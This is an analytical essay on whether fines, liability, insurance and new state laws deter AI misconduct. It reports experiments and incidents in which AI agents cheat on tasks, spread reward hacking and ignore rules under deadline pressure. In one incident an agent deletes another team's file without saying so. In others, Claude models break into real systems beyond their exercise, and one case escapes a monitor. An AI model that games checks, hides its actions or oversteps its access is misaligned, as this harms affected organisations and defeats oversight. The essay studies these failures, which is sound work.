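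But the models did not respond consistently to costs either. In one version, the instructions said that certified suppliers were optional but that a large fine was likely. An uncertified supplier was probably the more expensive choice, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose one 82 per cent of the time. Other information sometimes had more effect than the fine. News that a regulator had fined another company raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. When the fine was small and an employee said the order was urgent, no model obeyed the softly worded rule more than 9 per cent of the time.

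The results for any one model and condition are rough because they come from at most 25 trials. The fine and its likelihood also rose together, so the results don't show which of them the models responded to. The company would have paid the fine and the bot had nothing of its own to lose, so the experiment measured how a model weighs its employer's money against a rule. Thompson's case is different because the AI is protecting its own zinc. The models tested are also well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

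### Other tests of punishment

Few other experiments vary the punishment. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents based on Grok in a simulated town where they could steal from, threaten or hit one another. Agents could report crimes, and proven reports brought a penalty. In one version, reports depended on witnesses, and 42 per cent of reports led to a penalty. In the other, a permanent record of every action raised this to 92 per cent. Nine of the agents committed a total of 28 crimes in the first version and 11 in the second. This fits the idea that more certain punishment deters crime, although the numbers are small and the researchers helped to design the record system.

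The tenth agent, which had instructions to create conflict, committed 86 per cent of all crimes. Sanctioned agents typically offended again within an hour of game time. This doesn't prove that punishment fails to work on AIs, because by the researchers' rough estimate crime still brought a net gain. An agent gained 80 points by intimidating someone and could expect to lose only about 69, because victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes. Thompson's AI would also have kept offending under those incentives.

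*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which four players each get 20 tokens a round and can put some into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the giver loses. When players could punish one another, people put in about twelve more tokens in the final round, while AI agents put in slightly fewer, whatever the size of the model. Having the means to punish did not make these agents more cooperative, although Assadi expects AIs to police those that steal from people.

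The threat of failing a task may influence an AI more than a fine would. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of computer-security exercises. With ordinary instructions, they cheated about a third of the time, for example by looking up published answers. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more. The new instructions also made the rules clearer, so the threat may explain only part of the drop.

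In *Business Arena* (2026), AI agents run shops in a simulated marketplace and pay fines if they trade without the necessary approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, or about $2,300 per violation. More capable models generally broke fewer rules. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from this whether these models were avoiding the fines or would have applied for the approvals anyway.

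AIs also learn from what other AIs are allowed to do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Assadi's argument depends on AIs drawing conclusions about their own safety from how others are treated. These agents did react to one another's treatment, but mostly by learning to cheat.

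A better test of deterrence would vary the size and likelihood of a penalty separately, and the penalty would take away something the AI had reason to keep, such as computing time for a long project. The test should also use the strongest current models, since results for older ones go out of date quickly.

### Cheating when nobody threatens a penalty

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space on a shared computer system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never mentioned it.

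GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

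Every model faced the same scenarios, so the gap must come from the models and how their developers built them. Google made both the worst model on the list and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8 per cent of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that models cheated in its security tests without being prompted to. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the five models tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, and the institute thinks this depends heavily on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it is.

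### Models that broke into real systems

More serious rule-breaking has happened outside simulations. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

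The company first thought the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded that they had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. Researchers re-ran the model from various points in the worst incident, with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A different model had realised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

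Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. One model looked for money, but only to pay for something it needed to finish the task. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has given METR access to investigate independently.

These models had a task and gave too little weight to the rules around it. They did not compare the gain from breaking in with the chance of a penalty, and they were not collecting resources for themselves, so they behaved unlike either Thompson's paperclip maker or the AI property owners Assadi imagines. The purchasing bots also gave the rules too little weight when an employee mentioned a deadline. The same assessment mentions that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business test, though it had earlier called the practice unethical.

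An AI without plans of its own has no reason to seize anyone's savings, but legal rights would not make it more careful unless it came to want what those rights protected.

The incidents also show how low the chance of detection can be. Anthropic found one January 2026 incident only in August, in a search of 481 million records. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would still have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

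Training seems to help. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, the model responsible for the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. For now, how reliably an AI follows rules depends mainly on how much effort its developer puts into making it do so, and therefore on what the developer stands to gain.

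### When safety pays for a company

Customers give developers one reason to make careful AIs. A firm that lets an AI agent use its bank account should pay more for an agent that cheats in one run out of 125 than for one that cheats in five out of eight. Public test results like Gray Swan's make that choice easier. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. An organisation did not have to be Anthropic's customer for Claude models to break into it, and the organisations they broke into could not have protected themselves by buying a different AI.

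Liability lets outsiders sue a company that harms them. In principle, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does 5 billion dollars of damage, and 20 million dollars of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing is worth doing because it prevents 25 million dollars of damage on average. But a company with assets of 1 billion dollars can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. Testing would reduce its expected payout by only 5 million dollars, so it would skip the tests. Only a company with assets of more than 4 billion dollars would pay for them voluntarily.

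This is the weakness noted earlier in Hanson's argument about makers and their mistakes. After a disaster that killed everyone, there would be nobody to sue. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that a company pays for the risk while someone can still collect. Courts would have to estimate how bad an accident might have been, which is much harder than measuring the harm it did.

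It can also be unclear whom to sue when no single AI caused the harm. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent cause an accident together, each agent's developer can blame the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists liability for such harm as an open problem.

Competition adds to the problem. Suppose two companies could each delay a new model by a month for more testing, which would save each of them 100 million dollars in expected damages. A company that delays alone loses 200 million dollars of business to its rival, but neither loses business if both delay. Each would prefer that both delay, but each will release immediately if it expects the other to do so. A rule that bound both companies would be enough to solve the problem in this example. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026)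 goes further, arguing that competition, profit and speed are at odds with safety in general, and that societies should treat AI as a shared resource and stop pursuing economic growth for its own sake.

### Character.AI and the limits of lawsuits

Character.AI's chatbots play friends and fictional characters. Families sued the company over the deaths of users who were minors, and in late 2025 this pressure led it to stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

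Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for a little over 32 million dollars, subject to court approval. That is about 3 per cent of what investors once valued the company at. If creditors and victims had claims totalling 320 million dollars and could collect only from the sale, they would recover about ten cents on the dollar.

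In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders, and a large part of that went to shareholders rather than staying in the company. The families suing Character.AI had also sued Google, which could afford to pay, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of the cases. If an AI company fails and has no rich partner to sue, its victims could be left with very little.

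The legal system did work in other ways. A court is supervising the sale, and TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had objected to letting Character.AI sell users' chats. Bankruptcy wiped out most of the company's value, but Character.AI says the service will keep running.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could fix part of this. If the law required every AI company to insure itself for far more than its own assets, victims could collect, and insurers would charge careless companies more. American fire insurers paid for some of the first safety tests of electrical equipment in the 1890s for this reason. A 1957 US law requires insurance for nuclear power. Reactor operators now share responsibility for up to about $16 billion of damage from one accident, and the law limits their liability beyond that.

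Many insurers are reluctant to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But some specialists sell cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays for losses when a chatbot makes mistakes and performs worse than expected.

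Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once, which could happen with AI because a few models run a large part of the world's AI agents. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 million dollars in a year because their AI fails. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 120, so it needs little more than 100 million dollars to pay them. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average loss is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the insurer owes 10 billion dollars, which few insurers could survive.

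AI developers also struggle to get enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. In September, a judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement in which Anthropic would pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. If ordinary copyright claims can reach five times OpenAI's reported cover, insurance on this scale would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. Insurers' reluctance suggests that they take the risk seriously, but excluding AI risks from policies only moves the losses back to the AI company or its victims.

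### New laws and small fines

Liability and insurance depend on courts and regulators, so it matters whether these institutions are keeping up with AI. American states have legislated quickly by usual standards. California, New York and Illinois adopted laws on the most advanced AI between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Measure | Start | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
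| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary: safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 |

The fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. California can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars for each violation. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's limit is also 1 million dollars for a first violation, and the law covers developers with more than 500 million dollars of yearly revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at 17 billion dollars, a rate at which the company takes in 1 million dollars about every eight minutes.

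Small fines can still work when obeying is cheap. If an incident report costs 200,000 dollars in staff time, a fine of 1 million makes filing worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent. A company that hides an incident also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But no fine of this size would persuade a company to delay a model that could earn it billions. And if AI companies respond to fines as some of the purchasing bots did, a low fine might even lead them to treat violations as an ordinary expense.

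Legislators could have chosen larger penalties. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, which is 100 million dollars for a model that took a billion dollars of computing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Union's AI Act allows fines for makers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, or about 2 billion dollars for a company with Anthropic's current revenue.

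The Illinois audits may also come too late to warn of a major change in AI. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them the first that any state has required, but they start in 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027. The federal government could also oppose the laws, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

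The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Under September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should check for. A voluntary accord can move faster than a law, but a company can leave it when keeping its promise becomes expensive.

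### Companies that ask for limits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation under which governments could block risky training runs, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

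David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation for their own benefit, often by making it harder for smaller companies to compete. Parts of the plan could have that effect. If evaluators and risk assessments cost every developer 10 million dollars a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of 500 million and less than 0.02 per cent for Anthropic. Exempting small companies would reduce the problem, as New York's revenue threshold does.

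The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, because it would mainly hurt whichever company was ahead. A company with a six-month lead could lose half of it by waiting three months. Companies that are behind would have a selfish reason to support the rule, but Anthropic is one of the leaders. It might still expect to gain in other ways, for instance if the government trusted it more than its rivals.

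Critics of the incentives argument can take these appeals as an admission that market incentives aren't enough. If customers, lawsuits and insurance already made caution profitable, the companies would slow down without a law. Instead, their leaders are like the two firms in the testing example, each of which would like to delay but would lose out by delaying alone. On this reading, the market is pushing companies towards risks that even their own leaders consider too high.

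Defenders can reply that companies in market economies have usually dealt with such problems by asking for rules. Banks and airlines also operate under rules that none of them would follow alone, and property rights and contracts have survived much new regulation. Three state laws passed in ten months and a functioning bankruptcy court suggest that American institutions are adapting.

Both readings fit the evidence so far, but the defenders' reading depends on legislatures passing rules in time. The state laws mostly require companies to publish, report and, later, submit to audits, and none of these duties makes a company wait. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a legislature that takes a year to pass a law faces about as much progress in that time as it used to face in two years.
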